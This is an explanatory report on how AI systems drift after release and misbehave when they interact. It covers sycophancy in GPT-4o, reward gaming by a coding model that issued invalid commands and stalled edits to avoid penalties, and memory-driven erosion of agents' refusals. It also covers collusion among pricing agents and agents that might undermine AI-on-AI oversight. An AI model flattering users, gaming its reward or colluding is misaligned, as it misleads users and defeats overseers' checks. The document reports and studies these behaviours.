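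OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the flattering update came to be released. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, the users liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the trial results.

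OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal monitoring had made it clear that the model was too agreeable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The company had retrained the model, which was not learning in use, but the problem came from the same cycle, in which people rewarded agreeable answers and the next version gave more of them.

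Cursor caught two smaller problems of this kind in Composer. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, since these never counted against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Through monitoring, the engineers noticed that a falling share of replies contained edits, and they changed the reward.

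Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk when a model trains on real use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who want their code to work will complain. This is plausible for code, because faulty code soon fails. Complaints are a much weaker check on advice or conversation, where a user may prefer an answer that is bad for her, as the GPT-4o trial showed.

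### Agents that revise their own memory and tools

Memory can make an agent's behaviour worse even when nobody tries to corrupt it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave an agent built on a large coding model three rounds of ordinary programming problems, from which it wrote itself notes on strategy. With these notes and no change to its parameters, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

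A system's behaviour can change suddenly. The same team ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it worsened sharply. The logs showed that shortly before this, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating from the customer. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was one model in one scenario, but a developer who had tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

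To test how agents make and reuse tools, the team gave eight leading models 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a program to unpack an archive of files, then have the chance to use it on an archive that could be malicious. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. In just over half of these, the tool was insecure from the start, so the 65.5% partly reflects poor programming. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could be used to identify the patients.

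Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, isolated the effect of memory more carefully. They let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful tasks. In a web-browsing test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without notes and 50% with them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 23%. All seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks with notes in all three of the study's tests.

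The content of the notes seems to be responsible, rather than the extra length they add to the prompt. When the researchers removed the notes and padded the instructions to the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful tasks on the browsing test and Claude 17%, almost the same as at the start. The notes describe how to get things done, and since every task they came from was harmless, they contain no example of stopping. Adding more notes to each request reduced safety further. When the agents went on updating their memory as they worked, none returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of over 800 steps safety continued to decline.

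Zhao and colleagues found that including some refusals in the memory reduced unsafe actions, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent that its notes were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Both teams used research software and models released before 2026. They did not test the commercial memory features of ChatGPT or Claude, where the effects may be much larger or smaller. But the effects were so consistent in direction that a company selling an agent with memory should now expect them and test for them.

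### What approval at release is still worth

If a hospital or a regulator tests a system before release, the results are evidence about the version it tested. They remain good evidence as long as the system and the way people use it stay the same. Each update weakens that evidence, and if the system stores memories automatically, its copies soon differ from one another, so testing one copy is no longer enough. Two firms that start with the same agent in January will have agents with different memories by March, and one agent may have handled an unreasonable refund request that the other never saw.

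Checking every update does not fully solve this. Suppose a developer releases a version every five hours and accepts each one if its score on a safety test is no more than 0.2 percentage points below the previous version's, because smaller differences could be chance. After 100 versions, or about three weeks, the score could fall from 95% to 75% without any version failing the check. The developer can prevent this by comparing each version with the one she originally approved, but only for behaviour she measures. OpenAI, for example, was not measuring flattery.

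Developers can limit how a system changes after release. They can freeze its parameters and memory so that the test results still apply to the product. They can also try updates on a few users first, have a person approve them, and keep old versions to go back to. Anthropic offers an option to review memory changes, and OpenAI lets users delete saved memories or turn memory off. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good, and would in some cases let volunteers test a model early.

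This reply is largely right, and it means that a developer who says she could not control what her system learned has usually chosen not to control it. But freezing a model has a drawback. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations that came into production at different times. Methods designed to learn each new configuration without forgetting the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Those alternatives included other ways of updating a model, so the figure does not directly measure the effect of freezing. But a model frozen before a new configuration arrived would have had no data on it.

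The figures on the benefits of memory come from companies with a commercial interest in it. The legal AI firm Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests when they used Anthropic's new memory process. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own results, in which recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one. Even if the real gains are smaller, they help explain why few customers would choose an assistant that doesn't remember them from one day to the next.

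Freezing a system also preserves whatever it has already learned. In half of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues built the memory first and then held it fixed. The agents were still less safe than they had been without the memory. Developers therefore have to test the system again when they freeze it.

Rollback depends on noticing the problem in time. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to do so. At Cursor's fastest pace, a developer would have issued nine more versions by then and would have to work out which was the last good one. Memory is harder to reverse because what the system learned can outlast its source. For example, deleting a chat from ChatGPT does not automatically delete a memory saved from it. Restoring the old GPT-4o also did not help people who had already acted on the new version's advice.

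## Why systems that adapt to one another are harder to predict

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can stabilise a model. Their proof does not cover a video site whose rival is training its own model on the same viewers, because the viewers' response to the site's recommendations then depends on what the rival is recommending that week.

Systems interact when their outputs become one another's inputs. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) gives the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama, and drama to sport. Neither broadcaster knows beforehand what the other will show.

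Each channel might leave the choice to a learning program. Channel A's program finds in its records that channel B nearly always shows news, so it learns to show sport and wins the slot. Channel B's program retrains on data from those evenings and switches to drama. A now loses every night, so its program retrains and shows news. B then moves to sport, A to drama, B back to news, and A back to sport. Each program learns the best response to its latest data, but that response is out of date as soon as the other program retrains.

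Guarantees that hold for a single learning system can fail when several systems adapt to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learner is certain to find the best strategy, but several learning at once may cycle and never settle.

### How many combinations there are

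If *n* systems each have *k* possible behaviours, testing them separately takes *n* × *k* tests, but their behaviours can combine in *k*ⁿ ways.

| Systems, with 10 behaviours each | Separate tests | Joint behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000,000,000 |

At one test a second, the tests in the last row would take about 317 years. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) met the same problem when they tried to simulate large games for *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Describing a game with ten players and ten actions each takes 100 billion numbers, because each player has a separate payoff for every combination of actions.

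Engineers can skip most of these combinations if the systems hardly affect one another. Testing ten systems in pairs takes only 4,500 tests (45 pairs with 100 combinations each), but misses any behaviour that appears only when three or more systems interact. Learning makes testing harder still, because what a system does on Friday may depend on what the others did from Monday to Thursday.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

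The two broadcasters are really playing rock-paper-scissors. Sato and colleagues studied two players who learn this game by adjusting how often they choose each move. If xᵢ is the chance that a player chooses move *i*, it changes as follows:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (average score of move *i* − the player's average score)

A win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then scores 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. A player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 1% and scissors 49% averages −0.12. Her chance of playing rock rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, while her chance of playing paper rises at only 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.0037. Paper is her best move, but she adopts it slowly because she rarely plays it. Her opponent is adjusting to her in the same way.

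If a tie scores nothing, the players' strategies circle the game's Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this game, that means each player chooses each move a third of the time. The strategies never reach the equilibrium, but they follow a regular path.

In a modified version of the game, a tie gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss, and some of the paths become chaotic. Exact rules determine everything that happens in a chaotic system, but tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction fails.

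Small differences in the starting point affected whether chaos appeared. The team started the first player at 50% rock and 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% paper, and calculated how fast a tiny error in these figures would grow. With a tie worth 0.25, the error grew exponentially when paper started at 1%, 2% or 3%, but not at 4% or 5%. With a tie worth 0.5, the 4% start was chaotic too. The fastest growth rate was about 0.06 per unit of time, which multiplies an error by about 2.7 every 16 units.

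These idealised learners adjust continuously, respond to average scores unaffected by luck, and forget nothing. *Coupled Replicator Equations* extends the model to players whose memory fades. Their learning can still become chaotic, but it can also settle into regular cycles.

Sato and colleagues suspect that making the players cleverer would not remove the chaos. An opponent who can extrapolate will exploit any regular pattern in a player's learning, so the researchers conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic. This is plausible when one player's gain is the other's loss, but players with a common goal have a reason to make themselves easy to predict.

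### How far ahead a forecast can reach

If any error in a forecast of two learning systems grows by a factor of *e* every 10 rounds, an initial error δ becomes δ × e^(t/10) after *t* rounds and reaches 0.1 after 10 × ln(0.1/δ) rounds. For a forecast of the chance that a system will choose some action, an error of 0.1 could mean predicting 40% when the true figure is 50%.

| Error at the start | Rounds until the error reaches 0.1 |
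|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 23 |
| One in a million | 115 |
| One in a billion | 184 |
| One in a trillion | 253 |

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 69 rounds. A developer is also unlikely to know a rival's system to one part in a million, since she can usually only watch what it does. With an error of one part in a hundred, her forecast is reliable for 23 rounds. That is over three weeks if the systems adapt once a day, but less than a second if they adapt every 10 milliseconds.

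### More players and faster learning

Sanders and colleagues studied how common such behaviour is in games whose payoffs are drawn at random and then kept fixed, rather than in games picked for their interesting properties. In their model, each player keeps a running score for every action. Each round, the player reduces the old scores by a fraction α, which represents forgetting, and adds what each action would have earned. The parameter β sets how strongly the player then favours actions with high scores.

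The outcome depends on the ratio of α, how quickly players forget, to β, how strongly they prefer high scores. If players forget quickly and have only a mild preference for high scores, they settle on one stable set of strategies. If they forget slowly and their interests conflict, their strategies usually become chaotic. In one three-player simulation, the chance of a player choosing a given action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

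The more players there are, the harder it is for them to settle. When there are many possible actions and the players' payoffs are unrelated, *p* players settle only if α/β is above √(*e*(*p* − 1)), with β adjusted for the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.5 for 101. But fast forgetting pushes players back towards choosing at random, so a large group may be stable only if its members learn very little.

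These results assume that payoffs are random and that all players learn in the same way. Payoffs on real roads and in real markets are not random, and people often design the rules to keep these systems stable. The simulations also had at most five players, with only four actions each, so the claim about large groups rests mainly on the mathematics. When players' interests mostly agree, their behaviour does not become chaotic in this model. If they remember enough, they settle on one of several stable outcomes, depending on where they start.

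Adding one player can be enough to make a game chaotic. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, studied ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with no reward for ties. The game is not chaotic with two players, but it can be with three in a ring, each playing against both neighbours. Testing the players only in pairs would therefore not reveal the chaos.

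Faster learning can also make a system harder to predict. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a population in which half the agents learn three times as fast as the other half. At low speeds the population settles down. Speeding up all the learning in the same proportion made it unstable or chaotic, although the agents and their incentives were otherwise the same.

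### Learning that can imitate a computer

In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) asked whether they could choose a pattern of behaviour and design a game in which learning would follow it. They proved that, given a suitable game, the learning rule from the rock-paper-scissors example can approximate almost any smoothly changing system as closely as one likes. For instance, they built a game in which the players' strategies follow the Lorenz system, the equations behind the phrase "butterfly effect".

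Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved that learning in a game can carry out any computation that a computer can. A program and its input correspond to a starting point for the players' strategies, and the program stops if and only if the strategies eventually enter a particular region. Computer scientists have long known that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no single program can determine, for every starting point in such a game, whether learning will reach a given region, which makes the question undecidable. Whether learners will ever get close to an equilibrium is also undecidable in general.

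This proof assumes that learning happens continuously, whereas real programs learn in steps. For step-by-step learning, the team showed only that it can imitate computations of limited length, if the steps are small enough. The game may also need an enormous number of actions. The team's upper limit is about 125 million billion, though they think far fewer would be enough. They also point out that a particular game may have no such problem. The result of Sanders and colleagues is probably more worrying for someone running a market or a fleet of vehicles, because it concerns typical games rather than specially built ones.

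### What stays predictable

Some things are still easy to forecast when learning is chaotic. In the game that Sato and colleagues studied, each player's long-run average score is the same as at the equilibrium, however irregular the path, although scores in single rounds vary more. Andrade and colleagues also note that guarantees about long-run averages can hold under chaotic learning.

The general pattern of play may be predictable too. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) used a small amount of data to reconstruct the rules of the chaotic game with a tie worth 0.25. The recovered model visited almost exactly the same range of strategies as the real game.

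A good average may be enough for a broadcaster that cares only about its yearly audience. Averages are much less useful when a single bad moment can do damage that later good moments won't repair. Sanders and colleagues also found that chaotic games alternate between periods of fairly steady payoffs and periods when payoffs swing widely. A developer who tested her system in a calm period could badly underestimate the swings.

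### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

The learners in these models are far simpler than the agents that companies now build from language models. Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, tried to set out what could go wrong when many advanced agents meet. They distinguish three kinds of failure by what the agents want and what people want from them:

- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Driving on the left is safe and so is driving on the right, but not on the same road.
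- Conflict: the agents' goals differ in part, and they end up with a result that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for anyone. If every diner's AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town and decides later, nobody can find a table.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high. It would also undermine safety schemes in which one AI system checks another.

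Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The one closest to the mathematics above is destabilising dynamics, which covers feedback loops, cycles, chaos and sudden shifts after a small change in conditions. In early 2025, they knew of no case of chaos in the most advanced AI systems. These systems often adapt through notes and conversation while their parameters stay fixed, so the equations for simple learners may describe them poorly.

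Network effects arise from how agents are connected. An error can spread from one agent to the next, and many agents may depend on the same few underlying models. Ten agents running on one model will tend to behave alike, which leaves fewer combinations to test, but if one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too.

Selection pressures favour whatever behaviour wins. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek developed sophisticated tool use and teamwork through competition alone. Another factor is emergent agency, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has alone. This is a case of emergent behaviour, which in research on groups means behaviour of a whole that no part was built to produce. The term has a different meaning in research on single language models.

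The remaining factors are private information, difficulty making promises that others will trust, and new openings for attackers. They matter here mainly because they give one agent more ways to surprise another.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure of interacting programs is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Hammond and colleagues put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and most prices recovered soon afterwards. Staff at the SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, investigated jointly. Their final report is dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

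The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth around $50,000 that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length, and other parts of it appear in press reports and a blog.

- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. The program aims to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders, long-term buyers and others take the contracts at first. Some traders buy E-minis and sell the matching shares, which carries the pressure into the stock market.
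- Up to 2:45:28: Within four and a half minutes, the E-mini drops 5% and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, drops 6%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In one 14-second stretch near the end, the fast traders alone trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, as the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) records.
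- 2:45:28: Offers to buy are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and then starts to recover.
- Until about 3:00: Some individual shares go on falling for lack of buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports prices from under a penny to $100,000.
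- 3:08: The E-mini is almost back where it was before the drop.

*High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes a feedback loop behind the fall. The fast traders soon resold what they had bought, often to one another, which raised the trading volume. The selling program was set to sell faster when volume rose. If the volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's sales rise from 1,800 a minute to 3,600, even if all the extra trading is resale and no new buyer has appeared.

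A simplified calculation shows when such a loop would sustain itself. If each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times within a minute, it adds *h* to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × *h* more contracts in the next minute. The sales keep growing by themselves only if 0.09 × *h* is above 1, so each contract has to change hands more than 11 times. Below that, the loop still speeds up the selling, but by a limited amount.

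### The dispute over the cause

The regulators concluded that the large sale triggered the crash. They warned in particular about automated selling that ignores price (quoted by the SEC Historical Society). But in his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, a nervous market and a shortage of buyers before the sale began.

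Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, second by second, and found that the fast traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, had responded to price changes in the same way throughout. The slower market makers changed their pattern during the crash. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts. That was too few because, according to FOW's figures, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and long-term buyers bought about 50,000, which left some 30,000 for others to buy.

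This finding does not clear the fast traders entirely. Behaviour that did no obvious harm from Monday to Wednesday may have helped to reduce liquidity on Thursday, when a much larger seller was present. A regulator who tested the fast traders' programs on the earlier days would have seen nothing unusual. Kirilenko and colleagues are not fully independent of the official account, because all four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the regulators had relied partly on an early version of their analysis.

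Kirilenko and colleagues summarise other explanations of the crash. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the large seller never placed orders for immediate sale at the prices buyers were offering. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that half of its orders were for immediate sale, which is strong evidence against Nanex's account. They suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and SPY broke down, so buyers in one market could no longer relieve selling pressure in the other. Easley and colleagues found signs of abnormal trading that appeared hours before the crash.

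Most of these explanations are compatible. A large sale seems to have hit a market that was already fragile, and the programs' responses to one another made the fall faster and deeper. This makes it hard to say whose program caused a particular investor's loss. The crash is evidence about interaction rather than learning, because the seller's program followed a short written rule that anyone could have read beforehand.

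### Editing bots and language-model agents

A much slower example comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run simple programs, called bots, that correct articles automatically. In the World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'*, a researcher who studied them reports that pairs of bots had been undoing each other's edits for several years without anyone noticing, even though they were all meant to improve the encyclopedia. The bots worked together better in the German edition than in the Portuguese one, although the rules and technology were similar. The researcher attributes this to differences between the people who ran the bots.

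In one of their own small experiments with language models, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. A separate model described each road scene to them. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. Fine-tuning itself may have made them worse drivers, so a pair trained on the same country's convention would have been a useful comparison. Still, neither convention is wrong, and testing one model on its own would not have shown the problem.

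A second experiment measured how errors build up over a chain of rewrites. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour, and tried to answer the questions from the new text after each rewrite. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% after the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce that fall, and someone who checked only one rewrite might well accept such a loss. Unlike chaos, this kind of decline is fairly easy to forecast once someone has measured the whole chain.

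GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, and newer models probably lose fewer facts. But Hammond and colleagues also describe GovSim, a test of whether groups of agents can share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, without using it up. The best of the 15 language models tested kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. When one agent starts to take too much, others often respond by taking more. The agents understood the task well enough to take part, so this looks more like a failure of cooperation than of ability.

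Harmful content can spread quickly through a group of AI agents. In a simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at every step, it passes a million after 20 steps.

Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated in ways nobody had planned, and on an unprecedented scale, in an incident outside the laboratory that July.

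### Slowing the interaction down

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses when a group of systems starts to behave abnormally, limits on how much and how often each system may learn, and control over whether systems update at the same time. The theory gives some support for limiting learning, since slower learning kept the population of fast and slow learners stable. But a firm that slows its own system may lose business to a rival that does not, so it has little reason to act alone.

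The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging because prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, but it applied only to the E-mini. The market-wide safeguards never took effect that day, according to extracts from the official report in Benzinga's *SEC Report*, and some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

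## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Everyone in the market noticed the 36-minute crash of 2010, but programs can also interact in harmful ways that cause no visible disruption. Suppose two shops each use a program to set prices, and each program learns by trial and error how to earn the most for its shop. Both shops may end up charging more than they would in ordinary competition, although nobody told the programs to do this and they never exchange messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. It is probably the best-studied emergent behaviour in learning systems, partly because economists can calculate the competitive price in a simulated market.

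### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to supply. In every round both firms choose a price at the same time. The dearer firm loses many of its customers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing. With 100 potential customers and prices in pounds, the model gives these profits for a single round:

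| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.47 | £1.47 | £22.30 | £22.30 |
| £1.92 | £1.92 | £33.70 | £33.70 |
| £1.66 | £1.92 | £41.20 | £20.00 |

The competitive price is £1.47, because when both firms charge it, neither can earn more that round by changing its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge £1.92. The last row shows why two separate owners find that price hard to maintain. If B charges £1.92, A earns the most that round by charging about £1.66. B then has a reason to go even lower, and firms that care only about the current round end up at £1.47. A firm that also cares about later rounds might not cut its price if it expects to lose more from its rival's reaction than it gains from the cut.

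### One step of Q-learning

Each firm in this market leaves its price to a program that uses Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers what both firms charged in the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, or states. The program keeps a table with an entry for every price in every state, 3,375 in all. An entry, written Q, is its current estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state. After each round the program updates one entry:

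new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best next Q)

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience. The discount factor δ is what a pound in the next round is worth today. "Best next Q" is the highest entry for the state the market has just moved into. Calvano and colleagues set α to 0.15 and δ to 0.95 in their main experiment.

Suppose both firms charged £1.92 last time and program A now tries £1.66. Its old estimate for this move is £660, and it earns £41.20. The market is now in the state "A charged £1.66, B charged £1.92", where A's highest entry is £620. The new estimate is 0.85 × 660 + 0.15 × (41.20 + 0.95 × 620) = £655.50. A earned more than usual this round, but its estimate for the price cut falls slightly because it has done poorly in the new state in the past. If the highest entry there had been £660, the estimate would have risen to £661.20.

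A program has to try a price to learn about it, so at first it picks prices at random. The chance of a random pick then shrinks steadily, and in the main experiment it falls to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

### What the programs learned to charge

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit gain, Δ:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

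A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means that the firms earn as much as a monopolist. The main experiment had 1,000 sessions, and the average gain was 85%, or about £32 a round in the market above. The team also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average gain stayed between 70% and 90%. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Random changes in demand lowered it to between 70% and 80%. A competitor that kept entering and leaving the market reduced collusion most, but the gain was still only a little below 60%.

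Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round and then let it go back to its learned strategy. The rival cut its own price in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut first lost money overall.

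Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. This finding made the study famous, because many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on the threat of such punishment. The conclusion had some further support, since programs that put little weight on the future (a δ of 0.35) gained only 16%, and programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish price cuts, did little better than competitive firms.

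### Punishment or poor exploration?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. They found the same high prices, and the same price war after a forced cut. Then they switched the learning off and ran tests that the earlier work had mostly run separately or not at all:

- They forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival responded by dropping its price, much as it did after a cut. A cartel would have no reason to punish that.
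- They matched each program with an opponent that charges a high price until somebody undercuts it, and the competitive price for ever after. Within four rounds 77% of the programs had undercut it.
- They calculated the most profitable plan against each program's actual partner. A single cut failed to pay in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best longer plan raised profits by 17.5% on average.

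The return to high prices was weak evidence of punishment. Two fixed strategies with only 225 possible states must eventually start repeating, and in 89% of the pairs every starting state led back to the same prices or the same cycle. Even programs with random tables returned to their old prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for the trained programs.

On this account, prices stay high because neither program finds the plans that would beat its partner. The programs gradually stop choosing prices at random during training, so their entries for unusual prices rest on a handful of trials, and nothing later prompts the programs to correct them. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated something like this explanation, and pointed out that after a small forced price cut both programs went even lower. They thought a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not do that. But a mechanical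 return need not be smooth, and their own chart of one session shows prices falling from almost any unusual state before they rise.

The newer study is more convincing, at least for simple Q-learners. Its main weakness is that most of its pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds rather than until their strategies stopped changing. The researchers retrained only five pairs under the original rule, and for those pairs the best plan gained 10.4%.

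As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains the usual terms, collusion is "genuine" if reward and punishment sustain it, and "spurious" if the programs have merely failed to find profitable ways to undercut each other. Customers pay the same either way, but the distinction matters because spurious collusion might disappear as programs improve. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites work in which collusion fell substantially once the programs had the information that lower prices sell more. It also cites a proof that high prices do not arise among certain learning programs if, after each round, they update their estimates for every price they could have charged, not just the one they did.

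### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

A more practical objection is that no shop could wait for these programs to learn. At a mid-range setting, they needed 850,000 rounds on average. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years to get through that many, and would lose money on random prices for much of that time.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs finish learning, and that a firm would first train its program in a simulation, which takes seconds. But simulation helps less than this suggests, because the programs learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When the team gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that is still tens of thousands of rounds at real prices, and 50,000 rounds at five minutes each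 take about six months.

### German petrol stations

Six months is not long for a petrol station. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the prices of every station in Germany from January 2016 to December 2018. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers had to infer this from behaviour. For each station they looked for the week in which each of three things changed most abruptly:

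- how many times a day it changed its price
- how large the changes were
- how quickly it reacted to a rival's change

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the middle of 2017, when the software became available.

Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that did not could mislead, because a station might buy it when its local market is changing anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would. A decision at Shell's headquarters affects whether a station gets the software but should be unrelated to local changes such as a new manager at that station.

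Adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale price) by about 9% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. This is the most telling comparison, because software that simply forecast demand better should have helped them too. Where two stations shared a postcode and only one adopted, margins did not change. Where both did, they rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%. (The size is less certain than the pattern: in an earlier version Assad and colleagues put it at 28%.)

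Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The researchers think this is because the programs learned over time not to compete, and they found that these stations became quicker to match a rival's price cut. Managers may also have needed a year to trust the software and stop overruling it. Nobody outside the companies saw how the programs worked, and the researchers could not tell from the price data whether two neighbours had bought the same one. The study is good evidence that software can soften competition between neighbours, but much weaker evidence of how it does so.

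### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no training in a particular market, so the objection about time hardly applies to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, each model received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with its own earlier notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the rival was a machine.

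The team compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit was the goal, while the second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions. They averaged 1.69 under the second and were markedly higher under the first, where profits came close to a monopolist's. The added information about lower prices cannot explain the difference, because models given the first version also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more.

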